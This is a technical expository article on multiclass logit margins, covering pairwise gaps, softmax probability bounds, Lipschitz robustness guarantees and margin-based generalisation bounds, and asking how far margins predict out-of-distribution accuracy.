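# Multiclass margins as a predictor of out-of-distribution generalisation: definitions and limits

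## Logits, pairwise gaps and the minimum margin

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by kind of animal, or emails into wanted and unwanted. Most modern classifiers compute a score for every class and choose the class with the highest score. The margin of a classifier on an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes. A positive margin means the classifier chose correctly, and a large one means every wrong class scored far below the correct class.

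Since the 1990s, researchers have used margins to explain why some classifiers make few mistakes on inputs they were not trained on. More recently, they have asked whether margins also predict how classifiers perform on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. The answer depends heavily on which inputs one computes the margin on and whether one knows the correct class. Readers can easily mistake a theorem about margins on training data for one about margins on unfamiliar inputs, because both use the same formula.

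### How a classifier arrives at an answer

For an input $x$, a neural network classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ real numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one for each class. These raw scores are called logits. They can be positive or negative and have no natural unit. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, written as argmax. Several classes can share the highest logit, so argmax is strictly a set, and Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) treat it as one in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*.

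A function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{e^{f_1(x)} + \dots + e^{f_K(x)}}.$$

Softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes every term positive, then divides by the total so that the terms add up to 1. The order of the classes stays the same. For example, logits of 2, 1.5 and −1 become probabilities of about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03.

Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it that determine the logits) to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network does on examples with known answers. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. The loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. With the three logits above, it is 0.50 if class 1 is correct, 1.00 if class 2 is, and 3.50 if class 3 is.

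Adding the same number to all $K$ logits changes neither the answer nor the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax. In *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification*, Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel (2016) use this fact when comparing definitions of the margin for support vector machines, an older family of classifiers whose training explicitly seeks large margins. Some of those definitions use the score of a single class on its own. A common shift can change the sign and size of such a margin without affecting any decision, so neither is meaningful unless a further constraint fixes the scores. The same shift leaves the difference between two classes' scores unchanged.

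A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a fixed vocabulary, so $K$ is the vocabulary size, often in the tens of thousands. It computes one logit for each possible next token, based on the text so far. During training, the correct class is the token that came next in the text. On a factual question, it is the token that gives the right answer.

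Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, analyse a very small model. It stores a vector for each input token, adds up the vectors for the tokens in the question, and multiplies the sum by a matrix to get one logit per possible output token. Their synthetic questions all have single-token answers, so each question needs only one classification. A longer answer would need one classification per token, each with its own margin.

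### Training, held-out and out-of-distribution inputs

The training examples are the pairs of input and correct answer that enter the loss. Researchers keep held-out inputs out of training and use them for testing. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) sets out and then extends the standard theory, which treats the training examples as independent draws from one unknown distribution. In this theory, a model generalises if it does about as well on fresh draws from that distribution as on the training examples. A held-out input may well be such a draw, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution.

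"Somewhere else" covers a good deal, and four kinds of shift are worth keeping apart:

- **Altered inputs.** The input is a changed version of an ordinary one, and the correct answer stays the same. The change may be noise or blur, or an adversary may pick it to cause a mistake. In the setting of Yin and colleagues, the adversary may move every coordinate of the input by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. Le and colleagues give the adversary a budget to spend across a whole dataset and forbid any change to the labels.
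- **Changed correlations.** A feature that went with the label in training stops doing so. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier can score well by detecting grass, and it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Grass is here a spurious feature.
- **New combinations of known parts.** Every ingredient is familiar from training, but not the arrangement. Lin and colleagues train models on facts of the form "$a$ leads to $b$" and "$b$ leads to $c$", then ask for the answer that follows from $a$ by way of $b$. This is a two-hop question, and $b$ is its bridge. They count a two-hop question as OOD if its bridge has never appeared in a two-hop training example. In most of their experiments the training set contains no two-hop questions at all.
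- **Unseen classes.** The correct answer is not among the $K$ classes. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs receives a photograph of a fox.

The margin can be computed from the logits and the correct label only if the correct class is one of the $K$ classes. It is undefined for unseen classes because they have no logit. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier has no logit for a fox, so every answer it can give for a fox is wrong. With adversarially altered inputs, the change has a natural size, the adversary's $\epsilon$, which allows arguments about distance that have no obvious counterpart for a two-hop question.

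Apart from any shift, it also matters whether an input was in the training set. Yin and colleagues mention a result by Madry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained to withstand adversarial changes correctly classified about 96% of the altered training images but only 47% of the altered test images, even though the kind of alteration was the same.

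### The pairwise gap and the minimum margin

Take an input $x$ whose correct class is $y$, and pick one wrong class $y'$. The pairwise logit gap between them is

$$s_{y'} = f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x).$$

There are $K-1$ such gaps, one for each wrong class. The minimum margin is the smallest of them:

$$q = \min_{y' \neq y} s_{y'} = f_y(x) - \max_{y' \neq y} f_{y'}(x).$$

The two expressions for $q$ agree because subtracting the largest rival logit leaves the smallest difference. Lin and colleagues use the same definitions and letters. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, also use these definitions, and write $q_{\min}$ for the smallest value of $q$ over a whole training set. Doğan and colleagues halve the gap so that it reduces to the usual margin when there are only two classes. Margins reported in different papers can therefore differ by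 a factor of two because of the definition alone.

The sign of $q$ determines whether the answer is right. Because $q$ is the smallest of the $K-1$ gaps, it is positive exactly when all of them are positive. This happens exactly when the correct class $y$ has a higher logit than every wrong class, making $y$ the only class in the argmax. If $q$ is negative, at least one wrong class has a higher logit than $y$, and the answer is wrong.

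That leaves $q = 0$, where the correct class shares the top score with at least one wrong class. Whether this counts as correct is a matter of convention. Le and colleagues count ties as errors, as do Yin and colleagues, who call a prediction correct if and only if the margin is positive. Doğan and colleagues allow the classifier to break ties at random. The choice makes little difference for most trained networks, which rarely produce exact ties, but it can matter in constructed examples. A classifier that gives every class a logit of zero on every input has a margin of zero everywhere. Its accuracy is zero if ties are errors and $1/K$ on average if ties are broken at random, while software that returns the lowest-numbered class in a tie would count every input from class 1 as correct. The convention does not matter if $q$ is proved to be strictly positive.

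The margin predates its use in neural networks. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) studied classifiers that combine the votes of many simpler ones. They defined the margin as the total voting weight for the correct label minus the largest weight for any single wrong label, and noted that an example is correctly classified exactly when this difference is positive. Because their voting weights add up to 1, the margin lies between −1 and 1. A logit margin is unbounded, and multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies $q$ by ten without changing the predicted label.

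Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, then built a training method directly on a margin for many classes. Most earlier methods had split such problems into several two-class ones. The loss that goes with their method, the multiclass hinge loss, is easy to write in terms of $q$:

$$\max\{0,\ 1 - q\}.$$

The multiclass hinge loss falls as the margin grows, reaches zero when the correct class's logit exceeds the largest other logit by 1, and stays there. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so larger gaps always reduce it further, even on correctly classified examples.

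### Why the minimum and not the mean

The mean of the gaps takes every wrong class into account, but it can be positive even when the classifier is wrong. If the logits are again 2, 1.5 and −1 and class 2 is correct, the gap to class 1 is $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$ and the gap to class 3 is $1.5 - (-1) = 2.5$. The mean is 1, although the classifier wrongly answers class 1. The minimum is −0.5, and its negative sign identifies the error.

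With a large vocabulary, the mean gap is almost unrelated to which token the model outputs. Suppose a language model puts one wrong token 5 logits above the correct one and the other 49,998 wrong tokens 10 logits below it. The mean gap is then about 9.9997, which suggests that the model is very sure of the correct token, even though it is about to output a different one. A positive mean therefore doesn't guarantee that the correct class wins, but a mean of zero or less does guarantee that the correct class doesn't have the sole highest logit, because the minimum gap can never exceed the mean.

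Training losses offer a second way to take every wrong class into account, and it avoids this mistake. Doğan and colleagues describe two support vector machines that both start from the pairwise gaps. For each wrong class, they compute a shortfall, which is the amount by which the gap misses a target, or zero if it meets the target. Crammer and Singer's machine uses only the largest shortfall, while Weston and Watkins's adds them all up. With gaps of 0.5 and 0.8 and a target of 1, the shortfalls are 0.5 and 0.2, so the losses are 0.5 and 0.7 respectively, leaving out the factor of one half. Because a shortfall is never negative, a large gap for one wrong class cannot offset a negative gap for another, as it can when the gaps are averaged.

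The evidence on which loss trains the better classifier is mixed. Doğan and colleagues found a serious weakness in the worst-rival loss, using an example with a single input that belongs to each of three classes with some probability. For certain probabilities, the loss is lowest when all three logits are equal, even though one class is the best guess. They proved that no schedule for the strength of regularisation (the penalty on large weights) fixes this in such a case, however much data the method has. After comparing nine machines in experiments, they recommended the one that sums over rivals.

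Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, report a contrary case. They generated problems with ten classes and inputs of 100 numbers, in which a linear classifier could get every label right. They trained one linear classifier with the Crammer–Singer loss and another with a loss that rates each class's score separately and is not the softmax cross-entropy, using 10,000 training examples for each. Over five repetitions, the average accuracy on 10,000 test examples was 94.4% for Crammer–Singer and 87.5% for the alternative, although the alternative has the better theoretical guarantee when the scoring functions are unrestricted. Long and Servedio attribute the difference to how the losses treat competition between classes. The Crammer–Singer loss depends only on how the correct class's score compares with the highest score among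 the wrong classes, whereas the alternative keeps pushing down the scores of wrong classes that are already below the correct one.

The two findings are compatible because the failure that Doğan and colleagues describe requires inputs whose label is uncertain, and Long and Servedio's theorem for the Crammer–Singer loss assumes that an error-free classifier is available. Neither result affects the use of $q$ as a test, since a positive minimum margin means a correct answer whatever loss the model was trained with.

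### From margin to probability

How much probability does a given margin guarantee for the correct class? Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{f_y(x)}$ gives

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{y' \neq y} e^{-s_{y'}}}.$$

The probability of the correct class depends on the logits only through the pairwise gaps $s_{y'}$. The cross-entropy loss is $\log\left(1 + \sum_{y' \neq y} e^{-s_{y'}}\right)$, which is how Lyu and Li write it.

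The sum has $K-1$ terms, all positive. One of them belongs to the strongest rival and equals $e^{-q}$, so the sum is at least $e^{-q}$. No term is larger than that, because no gap is smaller than $q$, so the sum is at most $(K-1)e^{-q}$. Putting these two limits into the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-q}} \;\le\; p_y \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q}}.$$

When $K = 2$, the two sides are equal and the margin determines the probability exactly. With more classes, the two sides differ and the margin only restricts the probability to a range. In the running example, with class 2 correct, $q = -0.5$ and $K = 3$, so the probability must lie between 0.23 and 0.38. Its actual value is 0.37.

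For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the room is enormous:

| Margin $q$ | Upper bound on $p_y$ | Lower bound, $K = 10$ | Lower bound, $K = 50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| 10.82 | 0.99998 | 0.9998 | 0.50 |
| 15 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | 0.985 |

With a vocabulary of $K = 50{,}000$ tokens and a margin of 1, the correct token has the highest logit, but its probability could be anywhere from about 0.00005 to 0.73. The low end requires all 49,999 wrong tokens to be exactly 1 logit below the correct one, and a trained language model would normally have far fewer wrong tokens that close. But even if only ten wrong tokens are 1 logit below and the rest are 15 below, the probability of the correct token is about 0.21. Guaranteeing a probability of at least one half requires a margin of at least $\ln(K-1)$,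 which is about 10.8 here.

Whether the difference matters depends on how the model produces its output. If it always outputs the token with the highest logit, a positive margin is enough for the output to be correct. Many systems instead sample the next token from the softmax probabilities. A correct token with a probability of 0.21 then appears about one time in five, even though its margin is positive.

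Lyu and Li define a smoothed version of the minimum margin, $\tilde{q} = -\log \sum_{y' \neq y} e^{-s_{y'}}$, which depends on every rival class. For any number of classes, $p_y = 1/(1 + e^{-\tilde{q}})$ exactly. The smoothed value is at most $q$ and, by the limits on the sum above, at least $q - \ln(K-1)$. Proofs about cross-entropy training tend to control $\tilde{q}$ first and $q$ only as a consequence.

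Lyu and Li's work also gives a simple test for whether a network has fitted its training data. If the cross-entropy loss on an example is below $\log 2$ (about 0.69), the correct class has a probability above one half, so it is more probable than any other class and every pairwise gap is positive. They assume that at some point in training the loss summed over all examples drops below $\log 2$. No single example's loss can exceed the sum, so every training example then has a positive margin. Software usually reports the average loss instead, for which the threshold is $(\log 2)/N$ with $N$ examples.

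A loss above $\log 2$ does not mean the answer is wrong, and the loss can even fall while the margin gets worse. In an example with 1,001 classes, all 1,000 wrong ones have logits 0.5 below the correct one. The answer is right, with $q = 0.5$, but the correct class has a probability of only 0.0016 and the loss is 6.4. If, after further training, one wrong class is 0.5 above the correct one and the others are 20 below it, the probability of the correct class rises to 0.38 and the loss falls to 0.97, but the answer is now wrong, with $q = -0.5$. A falling loss on unfamiliar inputs therefore does not prove that accuracy is improving.

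### Three uses of margins

**The training margin** is the minimum margin on the examples that the model learned from. Computing it requires the training examples, their labels and the model's logits. Comparing two models also requires a measure of the size of their weights, because of the rescaling problem. The training margin is used to predict that a model that classifies its training examples by a wide margin will make few errors on new inputs. Schapire and colleagues proved a version for voting classifiers, in which the error on new inputs is at most the share of training examples with a margin below some threshold, plus a term for the complexity of the classifier. Yin and colleagues state a similar bound for scores over many classes. Both assume that the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Yin and colleagues also cover altered inputs, but they alter the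 training examples too, and count those that some permitted change would push below the threshold. None of these bounds covers inputs such as a cow on a beach or a two-hop question.

**The margin on labelled held-out inputs** requires inputs from the situation of interest and their correct answers. Once measured, its sign records whether the model was right on each input rather than predicting it, and the share of positive signs is the accuracy. Its size shows how far, in logits, the model was from a different verdict. Researchers make a prediction when they use measured margins to draw conclusions about further inputs, or when they derive the sign from the training set-up before running any test. Lin and colleagues take the second approach. For their small model, under stated assumptions about the data, they prove that the minimum margin is positive on every unseen two-hop question if training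 includes examples that map each bridge to itself, and negative on every such question if it does not. Their result applies directly to OOD inputs and does not rely on a general link between training margins and accuracy.

**The top-two gap** is the highest logit minus the second highest. It can be computed from the model's output alone, which makes it attractive when the correct labels are unknown. The claim is that inputs with a large gap are more likely to be classified correctly, so one might hope to estimate accuracy from the gaps alone.

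The top-two gap is never negative and does not depend on which class is correct. It equals $q$ when the answer is correct. When the answer is wrong, the correct class ranks second at best, so $q$ is at most the negative of the gap, and a large gap means a strongly negative margin. For example, with logits of 2, 1.5 and −1, the gap is 0.5, while $q$ is 0.5 if class 1 is correct, −0.5 if class 2 is correct and −3 if class 3 is correct.

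The top-two gap and the minimum margin are easy to confuse because they coincide in some settings. In one of their proofs, Long and Servedio define a "gap" as the score of the top class minus the best of the rest. The proof assumes a classifier that is right with probability 1, so the top class is the correct class and the gap is also the minimum margin. That assumption may not hold on unfamiliar inputs. It fails for the fox in the cat-and-dog classifier because neither class is correct, although the top-two gap can still be computed and can be very large.

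## Scale, distance and small shifts

A logit has no natural unit, so the size of a margin means little on its own. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies every margin by ten and changes no prediction. For example, logits of 2, 1.5 and −1 become 20, 15 and −10. If class 1 is correct, its margin rises from 0.5 to 5 and its probability from 0.60 to 0.993. Training can have the same effect, because once a network classifies its training examples correctly, larger weights lower the cross-entropy loss further. A model with a typical margin of 5 is therefore not necessarily more reliable than one with a typical margin of 0.5.

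Within a single model, rescaling preserves the ranking of inputs by margin but can change their ranking by softmax probability. Suppose a three-class model gives the correct class gaps of 1 and 1 on input A, and gaps of 0.8 and 5 on input B. The probabilities are 0.58 for A and 0.69 for B, so B ranks higher. Multiplying the gaps by ten changes the probabilities to 0.99991 and 0.99966, so A ranks higher. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, use this instability to argue for the top-two gap as a measure of confidence. They prove that as the scale grows, the ranking by highest softmax probability approaches the ranking by top-two gap.

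Larger margins from a new training method may only reflect larger logits. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) reports a check for this on a method that rewards both large margins and stable predictions. On test images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, margins rose by 58% and overall logit size by only 5%. Pure rescaling would have raised both by the same percentage. In the same paper, one network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 46.1% to 51.2%, but the larger margins may not be the cause, because the method also trains directly for stability under perturbation.

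### Normalised and geometric margins

The normalised margin divides the margin by a measure of the size of the weights. In some networks, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies every logit by $c^D$, where $D$ is the number of layers. A network with no constant terms and with ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers by zero) has this property. Lyu and Li, in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, define its normalised margin as

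$$\bar{\gamma} = \frac{q_{\min}}{\|\theta\|_2^D},$$

where $q_{\min}$ is the smallest margin on the training set and $\|\theta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Doubling the weights of a three-layer network multiplies both the top and the bottom by eight, and the ratio stays the same.

This normalisation removes the overall scale, but the result still depends on how scale is divided between layers. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's leaves every logit unchanged. If each layer's weights had norm 1, however, $\|\theta\|_2^2$ rises from 2 to 4.25 and the normalised margin falls by more than half. The statistical theory of training margins uses other measures of weight size, which can rank models differently.

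The geometric margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Its units are those of the input, and rescaling the logits does not alter it because the boundaries between classes stay where they are. For a linear classifier with logits $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, the distance from a correctly classified input to the boundary with class $y'$ is

$$\frac{s_{y'}}{\|w_y - w_{y'}\|_2},$$

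and the geometric margin is the smallest of these distances. The strongest rival by logit may not have the nearest boundary. If one wrong class has a gap of 2 and a weight difference of size 4, its boundary is 0.5 away. Another with a gap of 3 and a weight difference of size 10 has a boundary only 0.3 away. The minimum margin is 2, from the first class, but the geometric margin is 0.3, from the second.

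No such formula exists for the distance from an input to a deep network's decision boundary, and computing that distance exactly is intractable. Researchers can search for the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction, which gives the true distance or an overestimate. They can also approximate the distance by dividing the logit gap by the rate at which the gap changes as the input moves. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a training method by Elsayed and colleagues that uses this approximation, because a search for every batch of training images would take a lot of computation. In that method, the margin is negative when the prediction is wrong. Liang and colleagues use "geometric margin" for a quantity in the space of the network's last-layer features, and a distance in that space is not a distance between inputs.

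### A guarantee for nearby inputs

There is one case in which a margin guarantees the correct answer on a changed input. It requires a limit on how fast the logits can change. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than $L$ times that distance. For the vector of logits, this means that every change $\delta$ to the input satisfies

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

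Let $\Delta_k$ be the resulting change in logit $k$. The gap between the correct class $y$ and a wrong class $y'$ then changes by $\Delta_y - \Delta_{y'}$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\Delta_y - \Delta_{y'}| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_y^2 + \Delta_{y'}^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

The factor is $\sqrt{2}$ and not 2 because $L\|\delta\|_2$ bounds the Euclidean norm of the two logits' changes taken together. If one logit moves by the full $L\|\delta\|_2$, the other cannot move. The gap shrinks most when the logits move in opposite directions by $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{2}$ each.

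Every gap starts at $q$ or more, so after the change every gap is at least $q - \sqrt{2}L\|\delta\|_2$. All of them stay positive, and the answer stays the same, as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{q}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and used it to certify image classifiers. Later work, such as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), still uses it to relate the logit margin to distance in the input space.

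With $q = 3$ and $L = 10$, the guaranteed radius is $3/(10\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.21. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises $q$ to 30 and $L$ to 100, which leaves the radius unchanged. In a 32 by 32 colour image, stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, a change of this size could alter one number by 0.21 or every number by about 0.004, which is roughly one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

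*FragileFlow* (2026) contains a simpler guarantee that needs no distance between inputs. The model's answer stays the same if every logit moves by less than half the margin, so with $q = 3$, each may move by anything less than 1.5. This applies to paraphrased sentences as well as noisy images, but the movement has to be bounded in advance, because measuring it would require running the model on the changed input, which would give the answer anyway. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) estimates the movement. It subtracts from the margin the largest reduction that a paraphrase within a set budget could cause, treating the model as linear near the original text. The estimate may therefore fail for heavier rewording.

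### How far the guarantee reaches

Overestimating $L$ makes the radius smaller than necessary. Finding the smallest valid $L$ for a neural network is computationally hard, so researchers usually bound each layer and multiply the bounds. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, even if no input triggers the worst case in all ten.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the effect on a small image network with ordinary training. The median guaranteed radius was 0.012, while the smallest successful attacks they found had a median size of 0.97, about 80 times larger. They estimated that the layer-by-layer calculation of $L$ accounted for a factor of about 40. They then changed the training by adding $\sqrt{2}cL$ to the logit of every wrong class before computing the loss, where $c$ is the desired radius, so that the correct class's logit had to exceed the others by at least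 that much. The median guaranteed radius rose to 1.02, and the smallest attacks found were typically 1.72 times larger than the guarantee. On a larger network for photographs of house numbers, this training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.3% to 96.4%, but raised accuracy against attacks of size 0.5 from 21.0% to 55.1%.

Useful guarantees are much harder to obtain for language models. Most of these models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through self-attention, and standard self-attention has no finite $L$ that holds for all inputs. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified the architecture and constrained the weights throughout training. With a bound on $L$ below 10, their 145-million-parameter transformer predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, against 39.4% for an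 unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of $10^{264}$, which leaves a radius of practically zero for any realistic margin. A guarantee has to use this proved bound, although the model's true sensitivity is probably far lower. On one batch of text, its largest internal activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

### From one input to a distribution

The argument extends to a set of shifted inputs by pairing each one with a familiar input. Suppose the model classifies the familiar input correctly, both inputs have the same correct answer, and the distance between them is smaller than the familiar input's geometric margin. The prediction cannot change over that distance, so the model also classifies the shifted input correctly. If 90% of the shifted inputs have such a partner, accuracy on the shifted set is at least 90%. The partners may be training examples,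 so margins on training data can guarantee a minimum accuracy on OOD inputs when the shift is small enough.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, develop this argument for data that drift over time. They consider two-class linear classifiers whose weight vector has norm at most $R$, so an example that scores at least 1 on the correct side is at least $1/R$ from the boundary. They measure the shift by $\rho$, the smallest distance such that each class's old distribution can be turned into its new one without moving any input further than $\rho$. If every example has a geometric margin of at least $1/R$ and $\rho$ is below $1/R$, the classifier still labels every example correctly after the shift.

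Their result also covers classifiers that make some mistakes. It uses the ramp loss, which is 0 for examples that score at least 1 on the correct side, 1 for misclassified examples, and falls in a straight line in between. If the average ramp loss before the shift is $\ell$ and the proportions of the two classes do not change, their proof shows that the error afterwards is at most

$$\frac{\ell}{1 - \rho R}.$$

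With a loss of 0.02 and a shift of half the margin $1/R$, the error is at most 4%.

The guarantee does not carry over from one small shift to the next. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the positive points start at (1, 1) and the negative ones at (−1, −1), and the classifier uses only the second coordinate, so its geometric margin is 1. The first shift moves the points a distance of 2/3, to (1, 1/3) and (−1, −1/3), and the classifier still labels them all correctly. The second shift is equally long and moves them to (1, −1/3) and (−1, 1/3), where the classifier labels them all incorrectly. Both shifts are shorter than the original margin, but the first reduces the margin to 1/3, which is less than the length of the second.

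Their remedy is to retrain after each small shift, using the classifier's own predictions as labels and a penalty on large weights to restore the margin. They tested it on handwritten digits that gradually rotate by up to 60 degrees. The original network classified only 32% of the most rotated digits correctly, and gradual retraining raised this to 88%. In a second version, they skipped the intermediate angles and instead mixed in a growing share of the most rotated digits. Gradual retraining then achieved only 33.5%. The theory's emphasis on distance would predict this poor result, because individual digits still had to jump about 55 degrees even though successive datasets overlapped heavily.

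*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Aounon Kumar, 2022) measures shifts by the size of a transformation, such as a change of hue or brightness, rather than by pixel distance. Applying random transformations to the model's input then gives a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy for any shift whose average size is within a set limit.

### Large shifts and changed answers

Many real shifts are too large for these guarantees. Kumar and colleagues used a collection of American high-school portraits. A network trained to classify gender on portraits from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on held-out portraits from those years, but 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. The later portraits show different people, and there is no reason to think that each is within a small pixel distance of an earlier one.

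Even ordinary noise is large by this measure. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of an image's 3,072 numbers has a total size of about 5.5, about 26 times the radius of 0.21 in the example above. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) studied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog. A standard network's accuracy fell from 95.1% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 74.6% on corrupted ones. Networks trained on adversarially altered images reached 82.7% on corrupted images when each number could change by at most 1/255 in training, but only 73.8% when the limit was 8/255.

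These results count against using the guaranteed radius as a general predictor, since training for a larger radius gave worse results on corruptions. However, training against tiny changes also helped with changes far larger than the training limit, which the Lipschitz argument does not explain. The benefit also depended on the data. On a 100-class set of larger photographs, the best gain was from 47.5% to 48.4%.

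The argument also assumes that small shifts preserve the correct answer. If a shift changes it, a correct prediction that is guaranteed to stay constant becomes wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on handwritten digits, where changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. They took a network proven to keep the original, correct label on 87% of test images if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. Within that limit, they altered 100 digits by computer and 50 by hand, trying to make people read them as different digits, and asked 40 people to label the results. Although the proof was valid, the network agreed with the human labels on only 63% of the first group and 12% of the second.

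A better measure of distance would not easily solve this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is as hard as solving the classification task to find a distance under which inputs with the same answer are always closer together than inputs with different answers.

### When logit gaps track distance

Even without a useful value of $L$, logit gaps might still rank inputs correctly by their distance from a boundary. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a model margin-consistent if a larger gap always goes with a larger geometric margin. They use the gap between the two largest logits, which equals the minimum margin only when the prediction is correct. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every distance, some threshold on the gap separates the inputs whose predicted class a change of that size can flip from the rest.

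The Lipschitz property does not imply margin consistency. It prevents an input near a boundary from having a very large gap, but an input far from every boundary can still have a small one. Whether the ranking holds therefore has to be tested experimentally.

Ngnawé and colleagues examined 32 networks trained to resist adversarial changes, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. They estimated the geometric margin of each of the 10,000 test images by searching for the smallest change that altered the prediction. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of image pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A tau of 0.75 means that about 87.5% of pairs are in the same order. Tau was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, and 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two. For five networks trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, it was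 between 0.63 and 0.78 on 1,000 images.

Small gaps were a good warning sign in the 30 consistent networks. When the threshold was high enough to catch 95% of the images that a change of 8/255 per pixel could flip, it also wrongly flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust images. In the two exceptions, it wrongly flagged about 83%. The threshold ranged from a gap of 1.20 in one CIFAR-10 network to 11.04 in another, which illustrates why raw gaps cannot be compared across models.

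*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) offers a possible reason why a small margin works well as a warning that a prediction may flip. Across 84 trained image classifiers, the images whose predictions flipped under perturbation mostly had small margins. In the convolutional networks, the distance the logits moved was almost unrelated to the margin (rank correlation −0.02). If the logits move by similar amounts for all images, predictions are most likely to flip for the images with the smallest margins. These figures are for clean images, and Ngnawé and colleagues likewise tested margin consistency only on the training distribution, leaving shifted inputs to future work.

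## Why training margins were expected to predict accuracy

Training accuracy alone cannot show whether a network will do well on new inputs. Large networks can reach 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with either the true labels or random ones, but a network trained on random labels can only guess on new images. Some other property has to distinguish the two kinds of network, and from the 1990s onwards many researchers expected it to be the margin on the training examples.

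Their argument leads to bounds like the one that Schapire and colleagues proved for voting classifiers:

$$\text{error on new inputs} \;\le\; \text{share of training examples with margin at most } \gamma \;+\; \frac{\text{complexity}}{\gamma},$$

plus a small allowance for an unlucky draw of training examples. The threshold $\gamma$ is free to choose. Suppose the complexity is 0.02, and that 1% of the training examples have a margin of at most 0.1, 4% a margin of at most 0.5, and 20% a margin of at most 1. The bound is then 21% for $\gamma = 0.1$, 8% for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 22% for $\gamma = 1$. A classifier with wide margins can afford a high threshold, which keeps the last term small.

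### How a wide margin lowers the complexity

Complexity here means, roughly, the number of meaningfully different classifiers that training could have produced. If there are very many, one of them will probably fit the training examples by luck. A simplified version of the proof shows where the margin comes in:

1. Fix one classifier before drawing the training examples. Its error rate on $N$ random examples will be close to its error rate on the whole distribution.
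2. Training breaks this argument, because it picks the classifier after seeing the examples, and from an infinite set.
3. Suppose the chosen classifier has a margin above $\gamma$ on some example. Any other classifier whose logits all lie within $\gamma/2$ of the chosen one's also gets that example right.
4. A finite list of representatives can therefore stand in for the infinite set, provided that every classifier has a representative within $\gamma/2$.
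5. With $M$ classifiers on the list, there is a 95% chance that no representative's true error exceeds its training error by more than $\sqrt{\ln(20M)/(2N)}$.
6. A larger $\gamma$ lets the representatives lie further apart, so a shorter list is enough and the possible excess shrinks.

With 50,000 training examples, a list of a million classifiers allows an excess of 1.3 percentage points. A list of $10^{1000}$ allows 15.

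Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, gave a bound of this kind for two-class neural networks and published a full version in 1998. He measured complexity by the fat-shattering dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in a set can produce every pattern of highs and lows, where a high is at least $\gamma$ above a reference level fixed for each input and a low is at least $\gamma$ below it. The dimension never increases as $\gamma$ grows.

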